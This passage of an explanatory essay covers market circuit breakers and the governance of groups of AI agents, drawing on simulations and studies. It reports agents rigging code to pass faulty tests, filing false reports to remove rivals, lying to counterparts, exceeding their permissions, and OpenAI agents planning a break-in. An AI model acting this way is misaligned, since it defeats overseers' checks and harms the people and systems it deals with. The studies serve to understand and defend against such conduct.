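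The Dow Jones index fell about 9%, short of the 10% needed to trigger a market-wide halt. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because the rules at the time allowed no halt at that level after 2:30 p.m., according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and trading firms.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two years later, one firm's trading software ran out of control without any rivals involved. Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight installed new order software before 1 August 2012, but a technician missed one of eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders happened to activate it. The old code split a large order into small ones. It should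 have stopped once the small orders added up to the large one, but in 2005 engineers had moved the function that kept count to another part of the software.

The software turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but nobody had connected it to the system that sent orders. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, so at an even pace they would have passed the limit in under a second. Staff watched them grow on a screen that didn't display the limit. Before the market opened, the firm's computers had sent 97 emails mentioning the fault, but staff did not generally review such messages. When engineers tried to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old code there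 too.

An automatic cap on the account could have stopped the trading without anyone having to diagnose the problem. American rules already required brokers to have such caps, and the SEC found that Knight had broken those rules.

### How halts and price bands have performed

Since 2010 American exchanges have lowered the thresholds for market-wide halts and added a price band for each share.

| Stop | What triggers it | What happens |
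|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous close, before 3:25 pm | All shares stop for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 2 | It falls 13%, before 3:25 pm | Another 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 3 | It falls 20%, at any time | Trading ends for the day |
| Price band (large companies) | A share stays for 15 seconds at 5% above or below its average over the last five minutes | That share stops for five minutes |

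Stopping one part of a connected system can remove information that other parts need. This happened with the bands on the morning of 24 August 2015. After a slump in Chinese shares, the S&P 500 dropped about 5% at the opening, too little to trigger a market-wide halt, but exchanges paused individual securities 1,278 times. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares. A fund normally trades close to the value of its basket because professional traders buy it whenever it is cheaper. With some of the shares paused or not yet open, those traders couldn't tell what the basket was worth, and many stayed away. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell by about 26%.

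The market-wide halts did better in March 2020, when fear of the coronavirus triggered level 1 on four days. The index fell further after every halt, to as much as 12% down, but never reached level 2. All 500 companies' shares were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, but its members run exchanges or trade on them, so they had an interest in that conclusion. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* reached a similar conclusion, but it comes from the exchanges' industry group, the World Federation of Exchanges. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* is more mixed. It finds that prices swung more just after trading resumed, but that investors also bought more of the worst-hit shares. None of this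 evidence cleanly separates the effect of the halts from that of the emergency measures the Federal Reserve was announcing in the same weeks.

China kept its automatic stops for four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. The index hit both thresholds on the first day. On 7 January it hit the 5% threshold within 15 minutes of the opening, and the 7% threshold about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

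The United States had a similar experience on 27 October 1997, when trading stopped for half an hour after the market fell about 4.5%, then closed for the day when the fall reached about 7%. Exchanges decided that the two thresholds were too low and too close together. In 1998 they raised them to 10% and 20% and added a third at 30%.

### When a threshold speeds up the fall

Closely spaced thresholds can cause what economists call the magnet effect, in which traders sell sooner because a halt is near. Suppose an investor needs cash today and the index is approaching a threshold that would close the market until tomorrow. She can sell now for 94, or wait an hour and expect 95. But if the market closes first, she must borrow overnight at a cost of 5. If the chance of a closure is p, waiting is worth 95 − 5p, so she sells now if p is above one fifth. Her sale pushes the index closer to the threshold,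 which raises p for everyone else.

A 15-minute pause might cost her only 0.5. Waiting is then worth at least 94.5 even if a pause is certain, so she has no reason to hurry. The danger therefore depends on the length of the halt as well as the threshold, which may explain why China's 7% rule did so much worse than America's.

*An empirical behavioural order-driven model with price limit rules* (2017) traces the prediction to Subrahmanyam (1994) and lists studies that disagree about whether it holds. Some find a magnet effect, others find cooling (traders slow down near a limit), and one finds a magnet effect when prices rise and cooling when they fall. The evidence is mixed even for China, where *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports cooling near the daily limits on individual shares. Those limits let trading continue at the limit price, so a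 trader who waits isn't shut out in the same way.

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found no sign of a magnet effect at the 7% or 13% thresholds in March 2020, noting that on 11 March the index fell 6.07% and then stopped falling. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, as prices caught up with overnight news. That left traders little time to rush to sell before trading stopped. Only the 18 March halt, which followed a two-hour slide in the index, gave the effect much chance to appear.

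### A test with AI traders

AI agents now trade in these markets. The American broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI agents by September 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for such agents and found none that can halt without first consulting the language model. One popular design takes about four minutes to make a decision.

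To measure how much damage this could do, Wang and Saxena showed three models a fake headline about an accounting investigation. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole position. They then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents behaved as the models had. The headline lowered the price by 0.1% with no agents present and by almost 10% with 400.

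The American price band triggered in none of the 300 simulated runs with the headline. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average that sets the band fell along with the price. For example, if a share slides evenly from $100 to $92 in four minutes, its average over the last five minutes is $96.80. The band is 5% below that, at $91.96, so the share can lose 8% without touching it.

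A quicker stop worked much better. It froze the agents' orders for ten minutes whenever a one-minute price fall exceeded three times the normal variation. This cut the fall from almost 10% to 1.1%. A second control, which stopped any agent that had lost 3%, helped when prices were already falling for other reasons. In one such crash, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened a 9.2% fall to 17.3%, and either control limited the fall to 9.2%.

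The effect of an automatic stop depends on what the agent does when it reaches its limit. When Wang and Saxena replaced the second control with a stop-loss that sold the agent's shares, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each sale pushed other agents past their own limits. Having the agents decide every minute instead of every four also made the damage worse, increasing the 17.3% fall to 35.9%.

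The quick stop also produced false alarms. In an hour with no shock, it froze 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Raising the trigger from three to five times normal variation reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

The simulated agents were unusually alike and acted on a shared four-minute cycle. When each had its own cycle, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, though 600 still caused one in 97%. More importantly, nobody told the models about the freeze, so the test could not have produced a magnet effect. An agent that knows the trigger has the same reason to sell early as the investor who needs cash, and copies of one model might all realize this at the same moment.

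### Caps on rates and spending

Some limits work without detecting a crisis. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), AI models bet real money on future events, each from a separate account of $10,000. A model can't borrow, move money between accounts or put more than 15% of its account into one market. Its first bet can therefore lose at most $1,500, and all its bets together at most $10,000. Software outside the model carries out every trade, so the model can't bypass the cap.

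Caps get harder to enforce when agents delegate work to other agents. If an agent with a budget of 100 gives three helpers 50 each, the helpers can spend 150 between them. *Agent Contracts* (2026) requires the budgets an agent hands out to total no more than its own. The paper was prompted partly by a team of research agents that somebody had launched with no budget or stopping rule. In its tests, no group broke the budget rule, and limits on repetitive work cut the amount of text the models processed by 90%. The tests examined accounting among agents under one system, so they don't show that a rival's agents would keep to a budget.

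A rate limit restricts how often an agent can act. It suits cases like the flooded job queue, where limiting each agent to one request a second, instead of 30, would have cut traffic by about 97%. The limit has to apply to all of a principal's agents combined, since the principal could otherwise get round it by starting more copies.

Slow spirals need a different limit. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) retells how two booksellers' programs drove the price of a biology textbook on Amazon to $23,698,655.93 in 2011. One program set its price slightly below the other's, and the other set its price about 27% above the first's. They adjusted prices only about once a day, so no sensible rate limit would have stopped them, but a maximum price would have.

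Limits can also fail when an agent relies on an outdated one. Reid and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent with permission to spend $20,000. Its principal cuts the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation, but the agent checked its limit only at the start and closes the deal above the new one. Checking again at the moment of payment would prevent this.

They also recommend that people review purchases above a set value, and accept that this slows purchasing. A reviewer who needs two minutes for each purchase can handle 30 an hour. If 100 agents each send one an hour, either most of them wait or the reviewer starts approving purchases without reading them. A high threshold keeps the queue short but lets through many small purchases that could add up to a large loss.

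### What to measure, who restarts, and where agents can go

A market-wide halt depends on one public number that nobody seriously disputes. Requests per second, money committed and files overwritten are almost as easy to count, but many harms between agents have no such measure. When OpenAI's agents shared a message board in July, counting their messages would have shown that they were busy, but not that they were planning to break into another company. A stop can also trigger on an indirect sign of harm, such as a sudden rise in traffic between agents that normally have no contact, but this causes more false alarms.

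The measurement that triggers a stop also has to be hard to manipulate. If heavy traffic halts a marketplace, an agent losing a negotiation could flood it to force a halt. Stock exchanges face less of this problem because moving the S&P 500 by 7% is extremely expensive.

Exchanges decide in advance how trading will restart. When a halt ends, the exchange that lists each share holds an auction to find a price at which buyers and sellers can trade. Knight had no such plan, and its staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. For markets made up of AI agents, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Google DeepMind, suggests a series of responses from rate limits up to a full pause, with activity resuming after the cause has been classified. Waiting for the classification is safer than using a timer when the cause might still be present,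 as it would have been at Knight, but it gives whoever classifies the cause power over every business that is waiting. Agents should probably also restart at different times, since the simulated traders did most damage when their orders arrived close together.

Automatic stops are easiest to coordinate when one operator controls the place where the agents meet. American exchanges needed common rules because traders could otherwise move to whichever market was still open. After the 2010 crash, CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require uniform price limits and short pauses across all stock markets. Coordination was still imperfect in March 2020, when CME stopped its futures by hand after a conference call, about a minute after each stock market halt began. Traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in those gaps.

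Agents on the open internet can move more easily than traders. If one marketplace pauses them, they can carry on by email or on another site. Tomašev and colleagues would keep agent markets separate from the internet and from real financial systems, with people checking what passes in and out. That would stop agents from moving elsewhere but give up much of what makes them useful. Reid and colleagues treat open environments as having no central authority, so no operator there could order a general halt.

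Owners can instead build the stop into the software around their own agents, so that it applies wherever the agents operate. They may have some reason to do this, because in Wang and Saxena's simulation of genuine bad news, investors whose agents sold without limits ended 4 to 6 percentage points behind those who held their shares. But the first agent to sell in a falling market gets the best price, so an owner who expects everyone else's agents to stop has a reason to leave the stop out.

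## Can shared norms keep competing agents in bounds?

A norm can work earlier than an automatic stop, because it changes what an agent tries to do, and the agent can follow it on any site or server. Four rules would probably have spared the three agents that rewrote the same program most of their trouble:

- Before changing anything shared, identify yourself and your principal.
- Do not disable, delete or disguise anything to hold another agent back.
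- If your work keeps disappearing, assume that another agent has conflicting instructions before you assume an attack.
- If the goals really do conflict, stop and ask a human.

The rule about conflicting instructions matters because suspicion alone can start a fight. Suppose two agents score 4 each if both hold back and 1 each if both attack. If only one attacks, it scores 3 and the other scores 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and each agent does best by doing whatever the other does. If an agent thinks the other will hold back with probability p, its expected score is 4p for holding back and 3p + (1 − p) for attacking, so holding back is better only if p is above one half. The agents in the rewriting experiment began by assuming sabotage, which puts p near zero, and they reached truces after they dropped that assumption.

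A norm is harder to maintain in a true prisoner's dilemma, where each agent scores higher by exploiting the other, whatever the other does. It works there only if agents are penalized for breaking it or care about more than their own score.

### Who has proposed such rules

Most rules of this kind are still proposals. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes that agents disclose their principals and purpose to the websites they use. In return, the websites would disclose how they treat agents, and could restrict them only by pointing to a concrete or reasonably expected harm. Full disclosure can cost buyers money, since a seller that knows why a buyer needs something can charge more for it. As a partial remedy, Reid and colleagues suggest letting an agent prove a narrow claim, such as having enough money, without revealing its bank balance.

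Reid and colleagues also propose writing standards of conduct into contracts or a platform's terms of use. Companies could then design their agents to meet those standards, and an arbitrator could use the standards to judge disputes. *Institutional AI* (2026) goes further and proposes explicit norms for groups of agents, backed by prizes, sanctions and designated enforcers.

A rule can fail even when an owner has adopted it. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a university lab that ran six agents for its daily work. The main agent's instructions included "Ask first" for anything it was uncertain about, but also "Be resourceful before asking." It went beyond its permissions after reading routine material not written to mislead it. Each instruction is sensible alone, but together they left the agent to decide which one applied. A clearer rule might have let it read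 and experiment freely but required it to ask before changing anything.

### Honest agents that can't book a meeting

Agents can have good intentions and still lack rules that their group needs. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, had agents schedule half-hour meetings for a professor and several students or teaching assistants. Each agent could see only its own principal's calendar and had no guidelines on how to talk to the others. When two GPT-5.4 agents tried to book a meeting with each other, they sent more than a hundred messages between them on average, because they kept exchanging thanks after they had agreed.

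Group meetings were harder to arrange. In one version, Claude Opus 4.8 acted for the professor and handled each teaching assistant in a separate conversation. It never arranged a meeting with three or more of them. With seven assistants, letting it see all its conversations at once raised the success rate from 0% to 90%, so the software around the model caused much of the problem. A group chat cut the number of messages sharply, but the agents replied before they had seen the latest message.

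Chugh and colleagues conclude that agents need shared rules about who should speak, when, and about what. For example, an agent that receives a proposed time might be allowed only to accept it or propose another. Software would enforce these rules as one of five layers. The other four would cover identity, reliable messaging, limits on inappropriate actions, and penalties.

Some evidence supports putting a rule in the software instead of the instructions. When Paliskara and colleagues had agents place group food orders for several users, they tried blocking each agent from ordering until it had read its messages. This fixed more failed orders than running them again did. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped when agents shared a computing budget, but no single fix worked in every setting.

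These rules assume honest participants. In the group chat, GPT-5.4 agents booked a meeting with three assistants in 90% of runs, but when one assistant's agent kept politely making excuses, the group never booked the meeting. Another dishonest agent told its counterpart that an appointment had been cancelled when it hadn't, and among GPT-5.4 agents the lie worked every time. Attackers had more trouble when one of the agents was Opus 4.8, although Chugh and colleagues had refined their attacks using the GPT-5.4 version.

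A norm of assuming good faith would make such tricks easier. Agents can learn to be more careful, and in another test by Anthropic, newer Claude models were better at comparing reports from four sources to spot which one was lying. But people dealing with a stranger can also rely on reputation and the courts, and Anthropic points out that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

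### When agents can report each other

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested what happens when agents police one another. They simulated three kinds of competition, each lasting 15 rounds. In the first, 16 to 64 marketing agents wrote social media posts for their products, and simulated users voted for the posts they liked. In the second, pairs of chatbots answered the same request, and users picked the better answer. In the third, 4 to 20 agents fished from a lake whose stock regrew.

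Every agent's instructions included a set of norms. The marketing norms came from Meta's advertising standards, which forbid deceptive claims. The chatbot norms came from OpenAI's usage policies, and the fishing norms came from a United Nations code on responsible fisheries. Agents could also report each other for breaking the norms.

Half of the agents in each group were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of these by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three competitions. For comparison, they trained the good agents on good advice and secure code. In other runs, they made bad agents with prompts, which ranged from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit order to use reports as a weapon.

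The simplest rule removed any agent that another agent reported, and a removed agent earned nothing from then on. In the social media and chatbot competitions, the agents trained on bad advice broke the norms more often than the good agents, but they also filed many false reports, so the rule removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained these agents to abuse a reporting system, yet some reasoned explicitly about using it to eliminate competitors.

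Agents that can report their rivals have an incentive to file false reports. Suppose ten marketing agents share 1,000 votes equally. An agent that gets one rival removed raises its own share from 100 to about 111, whether or not the rival did anything wrong. If the agent loses nothing by filing false reports, it should file them against every rival.

### Why the fishing case differed

Agents trained on the same bad advice filed mostly accurate reports when they were fishing, and the simple rule removed bad agents faster than good ones. This is probably because even a selfish agent gains more by reporting a rival that overfishes. If one fisher takes 10 fish a round and another takes 40, removing the first leaves 10 more fish in the lake, while removing the second leaves 40 more. On social media, an honest rival and a dishonest one can take the same number of votes, so a selfish agent can gain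 as much by reporting either.

This is encouraging for any commons where users can see what others take, such as the alpine pastures that Ostrom studied. A designer could try to create the same conditions elsewhere, so that each agent suffers most from rivals that break the rules.

But that interest helps only if the agents act on it. When Ye and Steinhardt prompted agents to be aggressive, those agents filed false reports against everyone in the fishing simulation too, even when their prompts didn't mention reports. Within three rounds, they had removed most of the fishers.

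### Making false reports expensive

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four more careful mechanisms. The scores below measure how well each one removed rule-breakers while sparing other agents, in the runs with agents trained on bad advice and insecure code. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better.

| Mechanism | What a report does | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing |
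|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Removes the target | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked | A small AI model checks it, and removes the target if the report holds up | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | As above, but a rejected report removes the reporter | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| RepVote | Counts according to the reporter's record; enough reports trigger a check | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | As above, but each false report costs the reporter more than the last | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

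To get these scores, they tracked the share of rule-breakers that the mechanism removed and the share of rule-abiding agents that it removed by mistake throughout each run. For the same share of rule-breakers caught, their best mechanism removed about half as many rule-abiding agents as the naive rule. If the naive rule wrongly removed 40 out of 100 rule-abiding agents, for example, the best mechanism would still remove about 20.

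Backfire's penalty was so harsh that it removed honest agents that had made a single mistake or whose accurate report the checking model had wrongly rejected. Among the chatbots, it did worse than chance. But it did better than any other mechanism when the bad agents had explicit orders to abuse the reports, because it soon removes agents that constantly file false reports. In that case it scored 6.83 among the chatbots, while EscRepVote scored 1.83. EscRepVote is the safer choice for a platform that doesn't know what sort of agents it will get, since it came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of competition and type of bad agent.

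RepVote gives each agent a reliability score of (2 + v)/(3 + v + f), where v is the number of its reports that turned out to be valid and f is the number that turned out to be false. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the target, and the checking model steps in when that total reaches 2/3. A new agent starts with a score of 2/3, so it can trigger a check alone. After one false report its score drops to 2/4, and it then takes a second report to trigger a check.

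RepVote lets an agent keep making false accusations as long as it mixes in enough true ones. An agent that files ten valid reports and ten false ones has a score of 12/23, or about 0.52. EscRepVote closes this loophole by counting the first false report k times, the second 2k times, the third 3k times, and so on. If k is 3, the agent's ten false reports count as 165, and its score falls to 12/178, or about 0.07. One honest mistake still halves a new agent's score, from 2/3 to 1/3, but the agent stays in the competition and can earn back some trust.

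The growing penalty only partly resembles Ostrom's principle that penalties should start small, because an agent that breaks the main rules is still removed at once if it fails the check.

A reliability score is also of little use if an agent can discard it. An owner whose agent has fallen to 0.07 could start a fresh copy at 2/3 and accuse somebody else. Ye and Steinhardt kept the same agents throughout each run, so this did not happen. Reid and colleagues note that this is why any reputation system depends on lasting identity.

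Reporting also depends on someone being willing to do it. Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), which describes a research project by the psychologists Sydney Levine and Michael Muthukrishna, points out that punishing someone is usually a burden on the punisher, so people are tempted to leave it to others. Designers of AI agents can decide who bears that burden, but they can't assume that agents will speak up, since there is no known example of an agent alerting a person in the Hugging Face break-in.

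### Agents that care about each other

A norm needs less enforcement if agents want to follow it. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules and penalties alone will always miss some gains, which agents with some concern for others can capture.

Their argument starts with what a contract can't enforce. Suppose two firms' agents build a program together. A contract can require both to contribute, because anyone can check whether they did. But if nobody can observe how hard each agent tries, the contract can't require high effort, and the agents may face a prisoner's dilemma over effort.

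More generally, a contract has to apply the same rule to situations that its enforcers can't tell apart. For example, a ban on switching off another agent's program is usually right, but if the program is leaking medical records, it may be best to switch it off immediately. If no arbitrator can verify the leak in time, a strict ban is wrong when the leak is real, and an exception for leaks lets agents falsely claim one.

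Huang and colleagues prove that when a contract has this kind of blind spot, self-interested agents lose some of the value they could have had together. The proof assumes that in some situations, no rule the designer could write would make the best outcome for the group an equilibrium, and the loss follows almost immediately from that assumption. The theorem makes the problem precise, but it doesn't establish how often the problem occurs in real contracts or how large the loss is. The result would not apply if those enforcing a contract could observe everything, or could impose unlimited fines on the right party.

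A prosocial agent here maximises its own score plus a weight λ (lambda) times the group's total. In the original prisoner's dilemma, if the other agent restrains itself, restraint is worth 3 + 6λ and exploiting is worth 5 + 5λ, so restraint is better once λ is above 2. Two agents with λ above 2 will get 3 each without any contract.

The experiments used the shared-lake test GovSim and a set of prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts. In GovSim, groups of prosocial agents earned more, sustained the resource more often and overused it less than selfish groups did, with every model and type of contract tested. Contracts also helped, though those the models negotiated were far from the best possible.

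### Can others take advantage of them?

Yes, because if the other agent exploits, restraint is worth 5λ to a prosocial agent and exploiting is worth 1 + 2λ, so the agent restrains itself whenever λ is above one third. Any agent that cares enough to turn down the temptation payoff of 5 will therefore also accept a payoff of 0, as an impartial agent does against a loyal one.

Huang and colleagues accept that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones unless there is some way to certify how cooperative an agent is. They consider only groups whose members all have the same λ, so their results don't show how one prosocial agent would do among selfish ones. The vending simulation gives a rough idea, since Claude Opus 4.8 was honest there but easily overcharged.

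A more practical agent might care about others only if they have a good record, which would combine prosocial preferences with something like Ye and Steinhardt's reliability scores. This approach would lose some of the benefit, because agents with no record would start out as selfish rivals.

It also matters whose welfare the agents count. If the agents of two petrol stations counted only the stations' welfare, they would collude. To prevent this, they would also have to count the customers' losses, which are harder to measure.

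### How cheating becomes normal

Shared norms can be harmful. The Centre for Human Progress notes that the sanctions that sustain cooperation among people can also enforce harmful practices, and a group of agents can pick up a bad habit without any sanctions. In a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team, Anthropic found that groups of agents reached more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did.

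Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, showed how such a habit can spread. He ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and registered his plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or break its instructions by rigging its code to pass.

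When GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, it cheated 7% of the time. Vaid put copies of it in teams that shared a record of everyone's earlier submissions. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. He traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty team record but not the sentence.

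Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted in the record, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. All of them had the same written rule against cheating, so most agents that saw the cheat followed the norm the record seemed to show instead of the written one.

Catching a cheat afterwards only partly kept other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read all the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed in the record for others to read, and 59 of 172 agents who saw it cheated. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Seeing a cheat seems to teach agents both that the group tolerates it and how to do it. Rejecting the cheat corrects only the impression that the group tolerates it. A platform that shares agents' work should probably hide rejected cheats,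 although this also makes it harder for agents to learn what the rule forbids.

Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. With one cheater on the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 after one message naming the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after a second message. But when the cheat was already on record as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

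Agents could also carry the habit into a new task. Vaid moved agents that had seen an accepted cheat to a different problem, where the record held no earlier work, and 70% of them cheated. The figure was 32% for agents that had seen no earlier work on the first problem either. When new agents took over with only the first agents' written notes, 39% cheated. Replacing agents that have picked up a bad habit may therefore remove most of it.

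Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. The record did not mark any work as accepted. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but only to 12% where honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents without one. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

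Whether an agent copies cheats also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 of its cases. But the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did in work by Hu and colleagues (2026), which Vaid cites.

These experiments made it hard for the agents to stay honest, because honest code could never pass every test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Many real tasks can be completed honestly, but some can't, possibly including some of the tasks that OpenAI's agents were stuck on before they broke into Hugging Face.

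### Conventions that nobody chose

Even when no agent breaks a rule, a group can settle on a convention that none of its members favoured. Baronchelli summarises a 2025 study in Science Advances in which he and his colleagues had AI agents play a naming game. Two agents at a time each picked a name, and both earned a reward if they picked the same one. Whole populations soon agreed on a name without being told to. Some populations strongly preferred one name even when no agent showed that preference individually.

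A small bias in how agents react to a failed match could produce this. Suppose 100 agents meet in pairs and pick A or B with equal probability, but after a failed match, both agents choose again and pick A 60% of the time. In the first round, about 50 agents fail to match, half of whom had picked A. After they choose again, about 30 of them have A, so the total for A rises from about 50 to 55. A keeps gaining in later rounds until nearly all the agents use it. Testing each agent alone would show an even split, because an agent alone never fails to match.

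Conventions about prices or fair offers matter more than conventions about names because they affect people's money, and those people may not notice the effect. Baronchelli describes a marketplace that Anthropic ran for a week in December 2025, in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. Some runs randomly assigned each person a stronger or a weaker model. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. People with weaker agents got worse deals on average, but they rated the fairness of their deals almost exactly as the others did.

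Complaints are therefore a poor way to find out whether agents' norms are fair. Testing whole groups is better, since it can reveal what tests of single agents miss. The tester would also need a standard of fairness that doesn't come from the agents. Levine and Muthukrishna plan to use such a standard to judge the norms in their project.

### Borrowing from human institutions

Anthropic's *The political economy of multi-agent governance* (9 December 2026) examines which human remedies carry over to AI agents. It covers five ways groups fail even when each member acts sensibly: overuse of a commons, too many rules, poor coordination, information cascades (in which each member copies earlier choices instead of using its own evidence) and free riding. Anthropic had seen four of these in its own groups of agents. It recreated the failures in controlled experiments and tried changing the agents'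 rules, processes and incentives. Anthropic is optimistic that such changes can fix some of these problems, at least in the short run, and describes its results as an early hint of which tools carry over.

The inclusion of excess rules is a useful warning, because people naturally respond to each new failure by adding another norm. The university lab's agent went wrong with two instructions that conflicted. Ten rules contain 45 pairs that might conflict, and forty rules contain 780. An agent may not weigh them all the same way each time. Centre for Human Progress cites tests by Tennant and colleagues (2026) in which four leading models changed a moral judgement in up to 22% of cases when the same considerations came in a different order.

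## Can AI agents bind themselves to agreements better than people can?

An agent can be paid to hold back under a deal, but not under a norm. Suppose a workshop earns 60 a night by running its machines late, and the noise costs a neighbour 40 in lost sleep. If the law gives the neighbour a right to quiet, the workshop can buy permission for any price between 40 and 60, and both gain. If the law lets the workshop make noise, the neighbour would pay at most 40 to stop it, which is less than the 60 the workshop would lose. The machines run late in both cases, and the law affects only how much money each side ends up with.

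The economist Ronald Coase made this argument in 1960 and also explained why such deals are rare. Finding the other party, haggling and enforcing the result all take time or money, and these transaction costs can easily exceed the gain. The workshop and the neighbour would gain 20 between them from a deal, so a lawyer's bill of 30 would stop it.

Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could remove most of the cost of bargaining. He works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, a delivery truck's agent plans a route past the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent asks for a fee to cover the diesel fumes, and the truck's agent either pays it or picks another street. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the agents drop the fee. Ten thousand people living near a factory could instantly form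 a bargaining group and name a single price for its emissions, which they would struggle to do through meetings.

A reader commenting on the essay points out that some friction is useful, because the effort people make shows how much they care. For example, AI has made it trivial to send a tailored CV to every employer, so employers now learn much less from receiving one.

### What cheap bargaining leaves unsolved

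Making bargaining easier doesn't reveal what each side is hiding. If the neighbour doesn't know how much late running is worth to the workshop, asking a high price can be the best gamble even though it sometimes loses a worthwhile deal. A state that can't tell how much its rival minds fighting faces the same gamble, and a faster agent would not remove it. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a trade is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure can achieve every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

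Holdouts are another obstacle. Suppose a building would gain a developer 1,000 and cost each of 100 homeowners 5. That leaves 500 to share, but if every owner must consent, the last to sign can demand nearly all of it. Krier suggests that the owners form a club. Each privately enters the lowest price they would accept, and software turns the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that owners then do best by being honest, because they all receive the same price and exaggerating only risks the deal.

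Whether he is right depends on how the software sets the price. If it adds up the owners' figures and divides the total equally, an owner who enters 105 instead of 5 raises the total from 500 to 600 and her own payment from 5 to 6. An owner loses nothing by being honest only if her figure can't raise the price. For example, the developer could offer 6 each at the start, and the figures would decide only whether the group accepts.

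Krier would also tax owners on the price they claim. At a rate of 1%, someone who blocks a project by claiming a house is worth $10 million would owe $100,000 a year. The tax would discourage bluffing, but it would also charge people who sincerely don't want to move.

Krier accepts that bargaining can't settle who starts with which rights. A poor farmer might sell a right to clean air cheaply because he needs cash now. Krier leaves the starting rights to law and democratic politics. He also wants courts to enforce the deals and the state to forbid catastrophic acts, such as releasing a pathogen, that nobody should be able to buy permission for. He discusses the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that rulers can't credibly promise not to abuse their power when nobody above them can enforce the promise. Public records of every deal would make abuse more embarrassing, as Krier says, but a ruler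 who can bear the embarrassment could still break the promise.

### The market where nobody noticed a bad agent

Some people will have better agents than others. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives the full results of the office market in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings. Anthropic gave each of the 69 employees $100 to spend and had Claude interview them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then negotiated without asking anyone to approve a deal.

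Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In the run that counted, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other runs, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These are large differences, since the median price was $12. People whose agent was Opus also completed about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set.

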